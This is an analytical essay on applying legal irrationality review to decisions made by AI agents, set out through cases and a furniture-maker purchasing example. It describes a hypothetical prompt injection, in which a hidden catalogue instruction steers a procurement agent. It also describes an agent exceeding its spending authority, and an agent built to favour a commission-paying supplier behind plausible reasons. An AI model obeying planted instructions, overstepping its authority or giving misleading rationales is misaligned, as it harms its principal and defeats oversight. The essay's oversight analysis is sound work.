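# Irrationality review as an oversight standard for capable AI agents

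## What irrationality review is, and the question for AI agents

Irrationality review is a standard for examining a decision that someone else is entitled to make. The reviewer overturns the decision only if no reasonable decision-maker could have made it, or if the decision-maker reached it irrationally. The reviewer does not overturn it merely because another option seems better. English courts developed the standard for public authorities and then extended it to private contracts, which often let one party decide something that affects both. For example, an employer may set a discretionary bonus, or a bank may value securities after the other party defaults.

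People and firms now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps on somebody's behalf. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop around a large language model, in which the system plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Along the way it makes many choices that nobody specified. Whoever delegated the task must decide how bad a choice has to look before they step in.

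### A purchasing agent and four choices

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its packaging. The firm tells the agent to keep the warehouse stocked with cartons, choose among suppliers on price, delivery and reliability, and spend no more than £20,000 on any one order. The warehouse needs 10,000 cartons within two weeks. The agent might do any of the following.

| Choice | What the agent buys | Price |
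|---|---|---|
| The best offer | 10,000 cartons, delivered in a week by a supplier with a good record | £10,000 |
| The dearer offer | The same cartons in the same week, from a supplier with a slightly better record | £10,300 |
| The absurd offer | The same cartons, delivered in two months, long after the stock has run out | £19,000 |
| The unauthorised purchase | A three-year supply contract on attractive terms | £60,000 |

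The firm is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the legal definition of agency as an arrangement in which one party acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control, and to which both assent. Software cannot assent in any settled legal sense, so these terms apply to AI agents by analogy.

The £60,000 contract falls outside the agent's scope of authority, the limits within which an agent may act. The firm can stop the contract without asking whether it was irrational, even if it is a bargain, because the firm never handed that decision over. Such limits need not be sums of money. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI disclose which decisions they consider too safety-critical for AI agents to authorise, and whether those limits hold in practice.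 An agent that makes a decision reserved for humans exceeds its authority however good the decision is, just as it does when it breaks the spending cap.

Authority is often vaguer than a cap. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law fills gaps in instructions with implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An agent told to send something by overnight mail may choose the courier, unless the principal named one. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent could probably buy tape to seal the cartons but could not buy a forklift to move them. When the limits of its authority are unclear, the agent can ask. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on behalf of individuals, counts asking before exceeding authority as part of obedience.

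A check on an agent's authority is most useful before the agent signs anything, because an unauthorised purchase is easier to stop than to undo. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the doctrine of ostensible authority, under which an agent can bind a principal to a deal the principal never approved. The doctrine applies if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority, and the other side reasonably relied on that. The furniture maker may therefore have to honour the three-year contract if it introduced the agent to suppliers as its buyer.

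Within its limits, the agent has discretion, meaning authority to choose among several permitted options. English contract law has a similar threshold for irrationality review. The law firm Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* reports that courts apply this review to a party "making an assessment or choosing from a range of options", but not to an absolute right, such as a lender's right to call in a loan on notice. Of the agent's possible choices, only the carton orders involve discretion, so only they raise the question of how far the firm should defer to the agent.

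### The outcome limb and the process limb

The test has two parts, which lawyers call limbs. Both come from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation*, a 1948 case about a local authority's powers. In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015), the majority in the UK Supreme Court applied both to an employment contract.

A decision fails the outcome limb if no reasonable decision-maker could reach that result. The absurd offer fails because nobody responsible for a warehouse would pay nearly double for cartons that arrive after the shelves have been empty for weeks. The offer that costs £300 more for a better delivery record passes, because reasonable buyers differ about what that record is worth and £300 is well within the range of their views. It passes even if a careful calculation shows that the extra reliability is not worth the money.

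Under the process limb, a reviewer checks whether the decision-maker considered the relevant matters and left out the irrelevant ones. A decision can fail this test even if its result looks ordinary. For example, the £10,300 order passes if the agent compared both quotes and both delivery records before placing it, but the same order fails if the agent never weighed the cheaper quote.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen. A manufacturer authorises a procurement agent to reorder consumables, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains a hidden instruction for any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders with the only vendor left, at 20 per cent above the market price, before the monthly review. Every order is within the cap. A buyer might sensibly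 pay 20 per cent extra for speed or quality, so each order could well pass the outcome limb. It would fail the process limb, because the agent ignored quotes it should have compared and followed an instruction from a party with no authority to give one.

The process limb is only as reliable as the reviewer's evidence about the process. The explanation or written reasoning an agent gives for a choice may not be what produced the choice. In the catalogue case, a log of the quotes the agent retrieved and the pages it read would probably help the reviewer more than the agent's own account.

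### Who makes the decision

The obvious alternative is merits review, in which the reviewer decides the question afresh and substitutes its own answer. A manager applying it would cancel the £10,300 order and place the £10,000 one. Under irrationality review, the same manager would leave the order alone, even if they preferred the cheaper supplier. The manager would overturn the absurd offer under either standard. The two standards give different results when a choice is defensible but not the one the reviewer would have made.

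In *Socimer International Bank Limited (in liquidation) v Standard Bank London Ltd* (2008), the Court of Appeal said that under a rationality test the decision remains with the original decision-maker, whereas under a fully objective test the court becomes the decision-maker. Likewise, a firm that decides every warehouse order afresh has taken back the job of buying and made its purchasing agent an adviser. So "irrational" means much more than "careless" or "a bit expensive". A standard of reasonable care is objective in the Court of Appeal's sense, because the outcome depends on the reviewer's own judgement of what a careful buyer should have done.

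### From the court to the firm

In a contract dispute, one party holds the discretion, the other bears the consequences, and a court with no stake in the bargain reviews the decision. When an AI agent holds the discretion, its principal both bears the consequences and reviews the decision, so the reviewer has a stake in the outcome.

The fit is also imperfect because contracts grant these discretions wholly or partly for the holder's own purposes, as Foxton (2018) stresses in *Controlling contractual discretions*. Under the duty of loyalty described in *AI Agents and the Law*, a legal agent must instead do everything within the relationship for the principal's benefit. Courts hold back partly because the parties agreed who would decide, and a judge should not rewrite their bargain. The furniture maker has no comparable reason for restraint, because a principal keeps the power to give new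 instructions and to revoke the agent's authority, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* notes. The firm does not owe its purchasing agent deference, but it may defer as a matter of policy because it expects better results.

Courts nearly always review a decision after it is made, when a claimant brings it to them, whereas a principal can also review before an action or during a task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes checkpoints that the designer sets in advance for particular actions, and reviews that the coordinating software requests during the work, for example when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual. The furniture maker could require approval for any order above £15,000, have the software pause if a week's spending runs high, and audit a sample of orders at the end of the month.

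The standard's effect depends on when the review happens. Before the supplier accepts, cancelling a bad order causes some delay. Once the cartons have arrived and the firm has paid, a finding of irrationality mostly helps with the next order. Late review is also open to hindsight, because a manager who knows that the supplier delivered late may judge a choice absurd even though it was sensible on the information the agent had.

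### The question and its difficulties

If a principal has given a capable AI agent discretion and the agent has stayed within its scope of authority, should the principal overrule a choice only when it fails the outcome limb or the process limb? At least three difficulties prevent a quick yes.

The capability gap is the extent to which an agent's competence at a task exceeds its reviewer's. If the gap is wide, the reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that the agent erred, which is a reason not to overrule the agent. But the outcome limb depends on somebody recognising an absurd choice, and the same reviewer may fail to do so. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the principal's right of control in agency law presupposes that the principal can still assess the agent's performance.

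It is also unclear whose reasonableness should count. In *Can Machine Learning and black box systems properly exercise contractual discretion?* (2023), written for the Society for Computers and Law, solicitor advocate Tom Whittaker considered firms that use machine learning to exercise their contractual discretion. He pointed out that such systems may find patterns in more data than any person could analyse, so a conclusion that no reasonable human could reach might be reasonable for the machine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) tentatively suggests that regulators use a human standard, under which an AI system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This standard has a practical advantage, because human peers can give evidence about it. It seems less safe as a test for individual choices, because the agent's departures from human practice could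 include both its worst mistakes and its best decisions.

The gap also varies by task. Reid and colleagues find that agents are strongest where software can check the output quickly, as in programming, and weaker in fields such as law and long-term planning. The furniture maker can check a carton price in a minute, but it is hard for the firm to judge whether a supplier will still be solvent in the spring, and it may be hard for the agent too.

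The number of decisions also matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining in supply chains, observes that automation lets firms negotiate with suppliers they could not afford to bargain with one by one, and that systematic errors grow along with the gains. Courts see only the rare decision that hurts someone enough to sue, and few people would sue over £300. If the agent picks the more expensive offer every time, each order is defensible on its own, but the losses add up. Finding them requires pattern review, which means examining many decisions together for a tendency that no single decision shows.

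The hardest cases may be self-serving choices that look rational. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives the decision-maker a reason to favour itself or a third party over the person affected. Suppose the company that supplies the purchasing agent earns a commission from the more expensive supplier and has built the agent to favour that supplier. The agent gives a respectable reason for the order, the supplier's better delivery record, and the order passes both limbs if the reviewer believes it. Some definitions of loyalty would also miss the conflict. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* treats an agent as loyal if it never binds its principal to terms worse than the principal's limit, and reports separately how much better than the limit the terms were. An order at any price the firm would have accepted therefore counts as loyal, even if the commission influenced the choice of supplier.

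### What "adequate" means

A standard of review is adequate if it leaves the principal with smaller total losses than the available alternatives. These losses include the bad choices that review misses, the staff time and delay that review takes, and wrongful overrides, which are interventions that replace an agent's better choice with a worse one. For the furniture maker, the available alternatives include merits review of every order, no review beyond the spending cap, and a tighter cap that leaves the agent less to decide, but not perfect review.

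Wrongful overrides are easy to overlook because a reviewer who intervenes looks diligent. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave AI models ready-made proposals to review. Some were correct, some breached a binding constraint, and some were compliant but suboptimal. On one set of 96 policy tasks, a reviewer with power to replace any proposal spoiled 85 of the correct ones with each of the two models tested. A narrower rule, which allowed replacement only when there was a mechanically verified breach and a compliant repair, spoiled none. But it also blocked useful corrections. On a second set of tasks, which involved choosing among public projects, it lowered accuracy on the compliant but suboptimal proposals by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

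The models were small, the tasks were synthetic, and no human reviewed anything, so a purchasing manager can learn little from the rates. Ali's narrow rule is also closer to a check on scope of authority than to irrationality review, and it would let the £19,000 cartons through. His accounting does carry over, though. In it, the better rule depends on how often the agent's proposals are right before review.

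Principals can measure some of this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests planting flawed proposals and recording what share the human reviewers override. This shows how often reviewers miss bad choices. But a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so a fair test also has to plant sound proposals and count how many the reviewers accept.

The balance also depends on the stakes. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) compares an agent that books a holiday with one that plans a public library and selects and orders the materials. It concludes that the library agent needs more supervision because it could do more harm. A standard that is adequate when an agent orders cartons could therefore be inadequate when it orders steel for the library.

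## How English courts have applied the test to contractual discretion

English judges have reviewed contractual decisions for irrationality since at least the late 1970s, and the cases give a fair idea of which decisions fail the test. The sample is skewed because it includes only disputes that somebody thought worth taking to court. But the cases show how judges apply the test to awkward facts and how often judges disagree.

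### From *Wednesbury* to *The Product Star*

In *Wednesbury* (1947), the Court of Appeal upheld a local council's condition that a cinema could open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under fifteen. Judges later applied the test from that case to contracts, with some reluctance. In *The Vainqueur José* (1979), a case about a shipowners' mutual insurer, Mr Justice Mocatta applied it but warned against expecting a lay body to investigate a problem in as much detail as a court would.

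*The Product Star* (1993) is a simple example of a decision that fails the test. A contract for the hire of a ship allowed the owners to refuse to send it to a port that they or the master considered dangerous. The owners refused to send the ship to the agreed loading port on that ground. The trial judge found that they did not in fact believe the port was dangerous, and the Court of Appeal upheld him. Lord Justice Leggatt said that a party who grants a discretion does not submit to the other side's "uninhibited whim". The party exercising the discretion must be honest, and must consider the matter properly after making any necessary enquiries.

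The owners had other ships calling at the port, so their conduct contradicted the reason they gave. The judges therefore did not need to decide how dangerous the port was, and a reviewer who knew nothing about war risks could have noticed the contradiction.

### *Socimer* and the bank's valuation

The next case, *Socimer* (2008), was harder because it concerned a matter on which honest people could differ. According to the Court of Appeal, Standard Bank London had sold emerging-market securities to another bank, Socimer, for settlement at later dates. In February 1998 Socimer defaulted, owing about $24.5 million, and two weeks later it went into liquidation. Standard could then keep or sell the securities to cover the debt, but it had to value them on the day the arrangement ended.

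Standard never made that valuation. It sold what it could over the following months, with one sale almost two years later, and credited Socimer with the proceeds as they came in. The liquidator's solicitors complained in 2002, and Socimer later claimed a surplus of $13.8 million.

The courts therefore had to reconstruct a decision nobody had made. Standard argued for the value it would have chosen in good faith if it had understood its obligation, while Socimer argued for the value a reasonable valuer should have chosen. A weakness of Standard's approach was that the evidence for it came from the bank's own employees, years later and during a lawsuit. Socimer's barrister called the evidence partisan and complained of hindsight, but he chose not to cross-examine the employees because he thought their evidence was legally irrelevant. Lord Justice Rix replied that a party who suspects bad faith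 should put the suspicion to the witness.

The trial judge, Mrs Justice Gloster, preferred the objective approach and relied mainly on Socimer's experts. Most of the disagreement about value concerned two assets. She valued a corporate bond at $3 million, compared with Standard's $500,000, and some Brazilian government debt at $8.5 million, compared with Standard's $3.5 million. One of Standard's experts thought the bond was worth close to zero because nobody would have bid for it. With interest and other items, she awarded Socimer just over $15.2 million.

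The Court of Appeal rejected her objective standard. It held that honesty, good faith and rationality limited the bank's discretion, but that a duty of reasonable care did not. During argument in this case, Lord Justice Laws made his point about who remains the decision-maker. Much can depend on that point, as the two approaches differed by $7.5 million on two assets. A court that asks what a careful valuer would have found has to settle on one number, while a court that asks only whether the bank's number was rational may have to accept anything within a wide range, which is widest for assets that nobody is buying.

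The court also said, as Travers Smith reports, that Standard was "entitled primarily to consult its own interests". Socimer's default had left Standard with securities that were hard to sell, and the power to value them was meant partly to protect it from that risk. Standard could therefore value them cautiously, even though each dollar off the valuation reduced Socimer's credit by a dollar. It could not go as far as what the court called "abusive self-interest".

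### *Braganza* and the missing engineer

Renford Braganza was the chief engineer of a BP oil tanker, the *British Unity*. He disappeared between one and seven in the morning on 11 May 2009, in the mid-North Atlantic. His employment contract entitled his widow to a death benefit, which she put at $230,265, unless "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers" the death resulted from his own wilful act. BP formed the opinion that he had killed himself and refused to pay.

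The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether BP was entitled to form the opinion it did about how Mr Braganza died. It did not have to establish the cause of death itself. The trial judge, Mr Justice Teare, had been unable to make a finding on the cause. He thought that an accident was a real possibility but not more likely than not, and that the evidence of suicide was too weak.

BP's team of five spent about four months on the investigation, interviewed 54 witnesses and looked at hundreds of documents. They ruled out hiding, collection by another vessel and foul play, which left an accident or suicide. Their first draft did not mention suicide, but the final version, which followed exchanges with BP's lawyers, called it the most likely explanation. The trial judge accepted that the team had leaned towards that explanation all along, but he thought their initial reluctance to say so suggested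 that they did not consider suicide clearly proven.

The team relied on six points. The judges in the two lower courts did not agree about what they were worth.

| What the team relied on | Trial judge | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| He seemed withdrawn, had no clean uniforms in his cabin and had let his record-keeping slip | Accepted only the point about records | Accepted all three |
| His usual shoes and sandals were still in his cabin | Saw little in this, as he could have worn work boots | Agreed, but thought it unimportant |
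| Family emails suggested personal or financial worries | Did not think it unfair that the team had not asked his widow about them | Thought the team was plainly right |
| He was unhappy about the ship's status and reputation | Accepted this | No separate comment |
| BP had withdrawn a bonus that he thought was his | Did not think this a cogent reason to infer suicide | Held that the team did not have to approach it that way |
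| Somebody might have opened a door to the deck during the night | Rejected this for lack of evidence | Thought it a very small point |

The report went to Mr Sullivan, general manager of the BP company that employed the ship's officers. He adopted the team's conclusion without making his own enquiries.

Lady Hale, who gave the leading judgment, thought this was where BP went wrong. The team had been looking for ways to improve BP's safety systems, and its recommendations about supporting officers under strain were sensible whether or not Mr Braganza had killed himself. But Mr Sullivan was deciding whether to deprive a widow of a contractual benefit, so he should have asked whether the evidence was strong enough to overcome the inherent improbability of suicide. The same mistake seems possible when one AI agent acts on a summary that another prepared for a different task.

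Lady Hale called the six points "straws in the wind". Mr Braganza's colleagues had found him entirely normal the night before. He was a Roman Catholic, for whom suicide was a mortal sin. He was planning an engine repair that depended on the weather, which gave him a good reason to go out on deck. Lord Hodge added that if Mr Braganza had been careless at the railings, there would probably be no trace of it, so the lack of evidence for an accident proved little. BP could also have concluded that it did not know what had happened, and it would then have had to pay.

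BP lost on the process limb because it formed its opinion without taking relevant matters into account. The majority did not find that BP's conclusion was absurd. Lady Hale noted that nobody had called it arbitrary, capricious or perverse, and Lord Hodge did not question the good faith of the team or Mr Sullivan. A reviewer who applied only the outcome limb would probably have let the decision stand.

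BP had conceded that it would pay if its opinion was unreasonable, so the process failure was enough to decide the case and the question did not go back to BP for a fresh decision. Without that concession, BP might have been able to consider the matters it had left out and reach the same conclusion again.

### How nine judges divided

Mr Justice Teare held that BP's opinion was unreasonable. All three judges in the Court of Appeal voted to reverse him, but the Supreme Court restored his result by three votes to two. Across the three levels, five judges thought BP was entitled to its finding and four rejected it, but BP lost because only two of the five sat in the Supreme Court.

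All five Supreme Court justices accepted both limbs of the test. The judges divided partly over what a manager should have had in mind. Lord Justice Longmore, in the Court of Appeal, thought that a non-lawyer could not be expected to direct himself on how strong the evidence must be for a finding of suicide. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, his court also thought the team had been careful to consider the probability of an accident. Lady Hale replied that employers have to know how to approach the important decisions their contracts leave to them, and that BP had lawyers to ask.

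They also disagreed about how much the six points proved. Lord Neuberger dissented, and Lord Wilson agreed with him. Lord Neuberger would have reviewed BP's finding much as an appeal court reviews a trial judge's findings of fact. He thought the six points together were strong enough to support the finding, and he gave particular weight to an email in which Mrs Braganza told her husband that he seemed "so afraid of life".

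*Braganza* suggests that people who agree on the wording of the test may still apply it differently. If a firm gave five managers the same standard, they could easily disagree about a close case. But a single case cannot show how often reviewers disagree, and the cases that reach the Supreme Court are harder than most.

The process limb itself is probably part of the reason. Lady Hale preferred to examine how a decision was made because a court that concentrates on the outcome may end up substituting its own decision. But a court examining the process still has to decide which matters were relevant. In *Braganza* the majority required BP to consider how improbable suicide was, and then found that the evidence fell short. Jason Varuhas, in *Three Issues in the Law of Contractual Discretion*, thinks they came close to deciding for themselves whether there was enough proof. A reviewer can therefore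 drift into merits review under either limb, and the drift may be harder to notice under the process limb because the reviewer seems to be criticising only the method.

### Why review is stricter in some cases than in others

Varuhas examined the English cases on contractual discretion and concluded that judges apply the test with "variable intensity". The wording of the test stays the same, but how strictly judges apply it depends on the type of contract, the nature of the power, the decision-maker's capacities and the interests affected. Judges have seldom set out the test this way, so the scheme is partly his reconstruction, but it explains results that would otherwise look inconsistent.

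How closely English courts review a discretionary decision probably depends most on the type of contract. Judges scrutinise employers' decisions more closely because employment involves a duty of trust and confidence, and usually an imbalance of power. They defer more to commercial parties because those parties can take advice and negotiate their own protections.

The nature of the power matters because some decisions require judgement while others are findings of fact. When a political party selects a candidate, it weighs many considerations that have no common measure, and a court will call the choice irrational only in exceptional circumstances. Employers have similar freedom over discretionary bonuses. A power to decide what happened to Mr Braganza is different, because that question has a correct answer. Varuhas argues that such a power is not really a discretion, since the holder is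 not choosing among acceptable options. Judges are also well placed to check facts, because fact-finding is a large part of their job and an ordinary trial gives them disclosed documents and cross-examination.

This closer scrutiny of fact-finding is contested. Judges who review public authorities are usually reluctant to reopen findings of fact, and Lord Neuberger wanted similar caution in *Braganza*. He compared BP to a trial judge, whose written findings never capture the whole impression of the evidence. Varuhas answers that a company does not normally issue formal findings, and that it can fill any gaps by giving evidence in court. The reviewing judge, unlike an appeal court, also hears the witnesses. His answer seems right for a full trial, but it is less convincing for a reviewer who has only ten minutes with a file.

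The distinction applies fairly easily to the furniture maker. If its purchasing agent reports that a supplier delivered late five times last year, the firm can check whether that is true. If the agent decides that five late deliveries outweigh a lower price, that is a judgement, and the firm has more reason to leave it alone.

A contract's wording can also deny a party the power to find the facts. In *Shurbanova v Forex* (2017), which Travers Smith describes, a trading company could revoke transactions that involved abusive trading. The judge held that whether abusive trading had occurred was a question of fact for the court. BP's contract instead made BP's opinion the test. Someone drafting an agent's instructions faces much the same choice between "if the supplier is insolvent" and "if you consider the supplier insolvent".

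Judges expect a more thorough process from a large company with lawyers than from a small voluntary organisation. They also give more respect to the judgement of somebody with relevant expertise, a principle that Lord Neuberger stated in *Braganza*. For example, a court may know too little about a specialist industry to judge how well an employee performed that year, so it will accept a wider range of conclusions from an expert decision-maker. Both practices would presumably apply to a very capable AI agent, so its principal might demand a good record of what it considered and then defer to its conclusion.

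The last factor is which interests the decision affects. BP's finding deprived a family of its benefit, and Lord Hodge was also concerned about the stigma of suicide. When a decision threatens somebody's livelihood, pension or reputation, judges may ask for evidence that the decision-maker weighed the harm and want a stronger justification for it. They are much less demanding when only another firm's profit is at risk.

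Courts can review a contractual discretion too strictly. In litigation over IBM's pension schemes, the trial judge asked whether the company needed to depart from expectations it had created among its employees, and effectively weighed the justification himself. The Court of Appeal rejected this approach because it came close to replacing the employer's decision with the judge's. The Court of Appeal asked whether the company had considered those expectations and had some rational reason for departing from them.

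In his Oxford thesis *Braganza*, Illsley (2022) objects to so many adjustments. He argues that contract law values clear rules and accepts self-interest to a degree that public law does not, so parties need to know in advance how closely a court will review a decision. He would let the intensity of review vary only where the contract implies a specific purpose for the discretion or where the power is to find or evaluate facts. His proposal gives less weight to differences in resources and in what the other side stands to lose, but fewer people would have to guess how strict the review will be.

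Some warning signs recur whatever the intensity of review, and a reviewer can look for them without redoing the decision. Varuhas finds that judges become suspicious when an employee receives far less than comparable colleagues, or when a decision-maker departs from its own policy without explanation or cuts a benefit to nothing. They also distrust reasons given only after the event. If a decision-maker cannot produce any evidence of how it reached its decision, that may also count against it.

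Under the test, a decision that rests on a good reason and a bad one stands if the good reason alone would have led to the same result. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the decision-maker would have done without the bad reason. This was difficult in *Socimer* even though the bank's employees could testify.

### Why courts resist process review in commercial cases

Travers Smith, which acted for Lehman in the first of these cases, surveyed how the courts have treated commercial contracts since *Braganza*. It concludes that the courts have been lukewarm about the decision and that successful challenges remain rare.

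*Lehman Brothers v ExxonMobil* (2016) arose from a $250 million repo, a form of lending in which one party sells securities and agrees to buy them back. After Lehman collapsed, ExxonMobil had to value the securities it held as collateral. The court refused to review the process ExxonMobil had used, because it thought such an inquiry inappropriate when the parties were an oil major and an international investment bank. It also accepted that ExxonMobil could consider its own commercial interests.

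*Lehman Brothers v Klaus Tschira Stiftung* (2019) concerned a standard contract for derivatives, the 1992 ISDA Master Agreement. When one side defaults under it, the other may have to calculate its own loss. The court said it should not readily assess in detail whether the calculating party had considered every relevant factor and ignored every irrelevant one. Such detailed scrutiny would encourage challenges, when the parties wanted a quick and certain answer.

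The argument depends on the setting. A party that has to value securities in a falling market may have only hours and poor information, so judges tolerate some mistakes. Varuhas adds that companies' concern for their reputations and future deals discourages some abuses before anyone goes to court. He also notes that this sometimes fails, since judges have overturned commercial decisions even under the lighter standard.

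A decision-maker can have considerable latitude and still lose on most of what it decided. For example, Travers Smith reports that Lehman overturned ExxonMobil's own valuations for the "vast majority" of the securities, even though the court refused to examine the process behind them. The firm does not explain on what ground, so the result does not show which part of the test was decisive.

Commercial parties also risk losing in court if they neglect how they make a decision. In *Tribe v Elborne Mitchell* (2021) the court held that a decision-maker should not take irrelevant matters into account or ignore relevant ones. In *Watson v Watchfinder* (2017) a company's board used a contractual technicality to refuse shares to option holders, who won their case. Varuhas cites *Watson* for the principle that the holder of a discretion must engage genuinely with the decision.

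Parties can also agree in advance to stricter review. The 2002 ISDA agreement requires "commercially reasonable procedures" when one side calculates what the other owes after a default, so a court will examine those procedures if the other side challenges them. The process review in *Klaus Tschira* was limited partly because of what the parties had signed.

### Acting in one's own interest

Courts impose these limits because the decision-maker has a conflict of interest, which Lady Hale thought was worse where the decision-maker was also much the stronger party. Varuhas (2017) points out in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law* that she based the review on the need to prevent abuses of power rather than on what Mr Braganza and BP had intended. Despite that purpose, the test mostly permits self-interested decisions in commercial contracts.

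In *Property Alliance Group v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2018), a bank could demand valuations of a borrower's properties at any time. The Court of Appeal held that the bank did not have to balance its interests against the borrower's. But the bank's reason for wanting a valuation had to be connected with its own legitimate business interests, and a rational lender had to be able to think that the valuation would help them. The borrower lost on this point. Other cases have held that a party with power to set charges may pursue a profit but may not set them at an exorbitant level.

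The court in *Macdonald Hotels Ltd & Anor v Bank of Scotland plc* (2025) took the same approach to a larger claim. According to Walford (2025), the bank had lent to the hotel group since the 1990s. A 2010 loan agreement generally required the group to get its lenders' written consent before selling assets. The loan fell due in 2014 and the group could not repay it. It later sold three hotels, including the Randolph in Oxford, and claimed that the bank had forced the sales by refusing to consent to other ways of repaying the debt. Fountain Court's *Commercial Court dismisses bad faith claims against Bank of Scotland* (2025) puts the claim at around £120 million.

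The judge accepted that the bank's power to refuse consent had limits. As Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court implies contractual duty on lender to act in good faith* explains, the bank could not refuse for reasons unconnected with what it perceived as its own commercial best interests, or if no reasonable lender in its position would have refused. The first limit concerns the bank's reasons, but it is much narrower than the process limb in *Braganza* because the bank did not have to consider everything that mattered to the hotels. The second limit is the outcome limb.

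The claim failed after a six-week trial. DWF's *Macdonald Hotels v Bank of Scotland* reports that the group's refinancing proposal would not have repaid the bank or reduced the group's debt relative to its earnings, and would have lowered the ranking of the bank's security. Those were ordinary reasons for a lender to refuse, and the bank only had to exercise its own judgement. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, according to Expert Evidence's *Macdonald Hotels Ltd & Anor v Bank of Scotland plc*.

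Varuhas finds no type of contract in which the courts have used this test to demand selflessness. In *Macdonald*, the bank did not have to weigh the hotel group's interests against its own, even though it had at times been a 50 per cent shareholder in the group through a subsidiary. This limitation matters when applying the test to an AI agent that owes its principal loyalty.

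## US benefit insurers: deferential review of a decision-maker with a stake

The English cases mostly concern parties who may look after their own interests, but American courts apply a similar standard to companies that owe loyalty to the people they decide about. Many US employers provide insurance that pays an income to staff who become too ill to work. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), governs most of this insurance and requires whoever decides claims to act solely in the interests of the employees and their beneficiaries. But the insurer that pays the benefits often decides the claims too, so it saves money whenever it refuses one.

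These insurers resemble the purchasing agent whose maker earns a commission from the more expensive supplier. They have expertise, make many decisions, and can usually give a respectable reason for refusing a claim. Their record is probably the closest thing to a large-scale test of irrationality review on a decision-maker with a conflict of interest.

### *Firestone* and the discretion clause

In 1980 the tyre company Firestone sold the five plants of its plastics division. The buyer rehired most of the 500 or so salaried staff in the same jobs at the same pay. Six of them claimed severance pay from Firestone under a plan that promised it after a "reduction in workforce". Firestone ran the plan and would have had to pay the claims itself. It rejected them, saying that selling a business did not reduce the workforce.

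The trial court let the refusal stand because it was not arbitrary or capricious, the deferential test most federal courts then used. The appeals court wanted merits review, which American lawyers call *de novo* review, because nobody could be sure that an employer spending its own money would be impartial. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Bruch*, Justice O'Connor (1989) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that also chose merits review, but for a different reason. Under trust law, judges defer to a trustee who has discretion, and Firestone's plan gave the company none. A court would therefore decide a claim afresh unless the plan gave its administrator discretion to judge eligibility or interpret the terms.

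The federal appeals courts did not all apply this default in the same way. The Fifth Circuit adopted the other circuits' approach only when it overruled its own precedent in *Ariana v. Humana*, as Fask and Herring explain in *A Uniform Standard of Review in ERISA Benefit Denial Cases*.

Justice O'Connor accepted that parties could agree on narrower review, so an employer or insurer could avoid Firestone's defeat by adding a sentence to the plan that provided for it. *A Court’s Review Of A Disability Benefit Claim*, an article for lawyers, suggests how to draft plans that secure deferential review and warns that the standard sometimes decides the case. A critic testified to the Senate Finance Committee in 2010 that courts had to defer as long as the policy contained certain language.

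One of the main reasons for restraint in contract cases is that both sides agreed who would decide. That reason is weak here because employees rarely help negotiate these plans, so it is hard to argue that they chose the insurer as decision-maker. The furniture maker would be in a similar position if the company that supplied its purchasing agent also wrote the terms on which the firm could challenge the agent's choices.

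### *Glenn* and the weight of a conflict

Wanda Glenn worked for the retailer Sears and had a severe heart condition. MetLife, which ran and insured the Sears disability plan, paid her for the first 24 months. It also directed her to lawyers who helped her claim federal disability benefits, and the federal agency found that she could not do any job. Three-quarters of her backdated federal payment went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers. MetLife then decided that she could do full-time sedentary work and refused to keep paying her.

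An appeals court set aside MetLife's refusal. MetLife had not reconciled its conclusion with the agency's, had emphasised one favourable medical report over more detailed ones, and had not given its own experts all the reports. It had also ignored evidence that stress made Glenn's condition worse. These were failures under the process limb, like BP's in *Braganza*, and the judges could identify them without deciding whether she was fit for a desk job.

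The Supreme Court upheld that result in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Glenn* (2008). Justice Breyer's majority opinion treats the insurer's conflict of interest as one factor among several, which can decide the case when the others are closely balanced. The conflict matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if it keeps its claims staff away from its finance staff or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. English judges also vary the intensity of review with the circumstances, but Breyer's opinion is unusual in listing steps a conflicted decision-maker can take to earn more deference.

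The majority kept deferential review partly because so many claims are refused. It cited an estimate that 1.9 million members of ERISA plans had health claims refused each year, and compared this with the 257,507 civil cases of every kind filed in federal court in 2007. Even a small share of those refusals would have overwhelmed the courts if judges had to decide each one afresh. A principal whose AI agent makes thousands of choices a day would have similar trouble deciding each one afresh.

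Chief Justice Roberts would have considered the conflict of interest only where there was evidence that it had affected the decision. He objected that the majority's approach would increase scrutiny in most ERISA cases, because most refusals come from administrators who also pay benefits. Justice Kennedy accepted the majority's framework but wanted to send the case back so that MetLife could show what safeguards it had.

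Justice Scalia, in dissent, relied on trust law, under which a trustee abuses his discretion by acting dishonestly or from an improper motive, failing to use judgement, or going beyond the bounds of reasonable judgement. He thought a conflict of interest was relevant only to motive. "Reasonable is reasonable", he wrote, whoever makes the decision. If a conflict could make a reasonable decision unreasonable, he argued, a trustee might have to avoid a reasonable option that looked self-serving, even when he honestly believed it was better for the beneficiary.

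Scalia's argument is strong when a reviewer has a single decision to judge. But someone has to find evidence of motive, which one well-reasoned refusal is unlikely to contain. If an insurer picks the cheaper answer whenever two answers are reasonable, a reviewer can see that preference only by looking across many claims.

### The Unum/Provident episode

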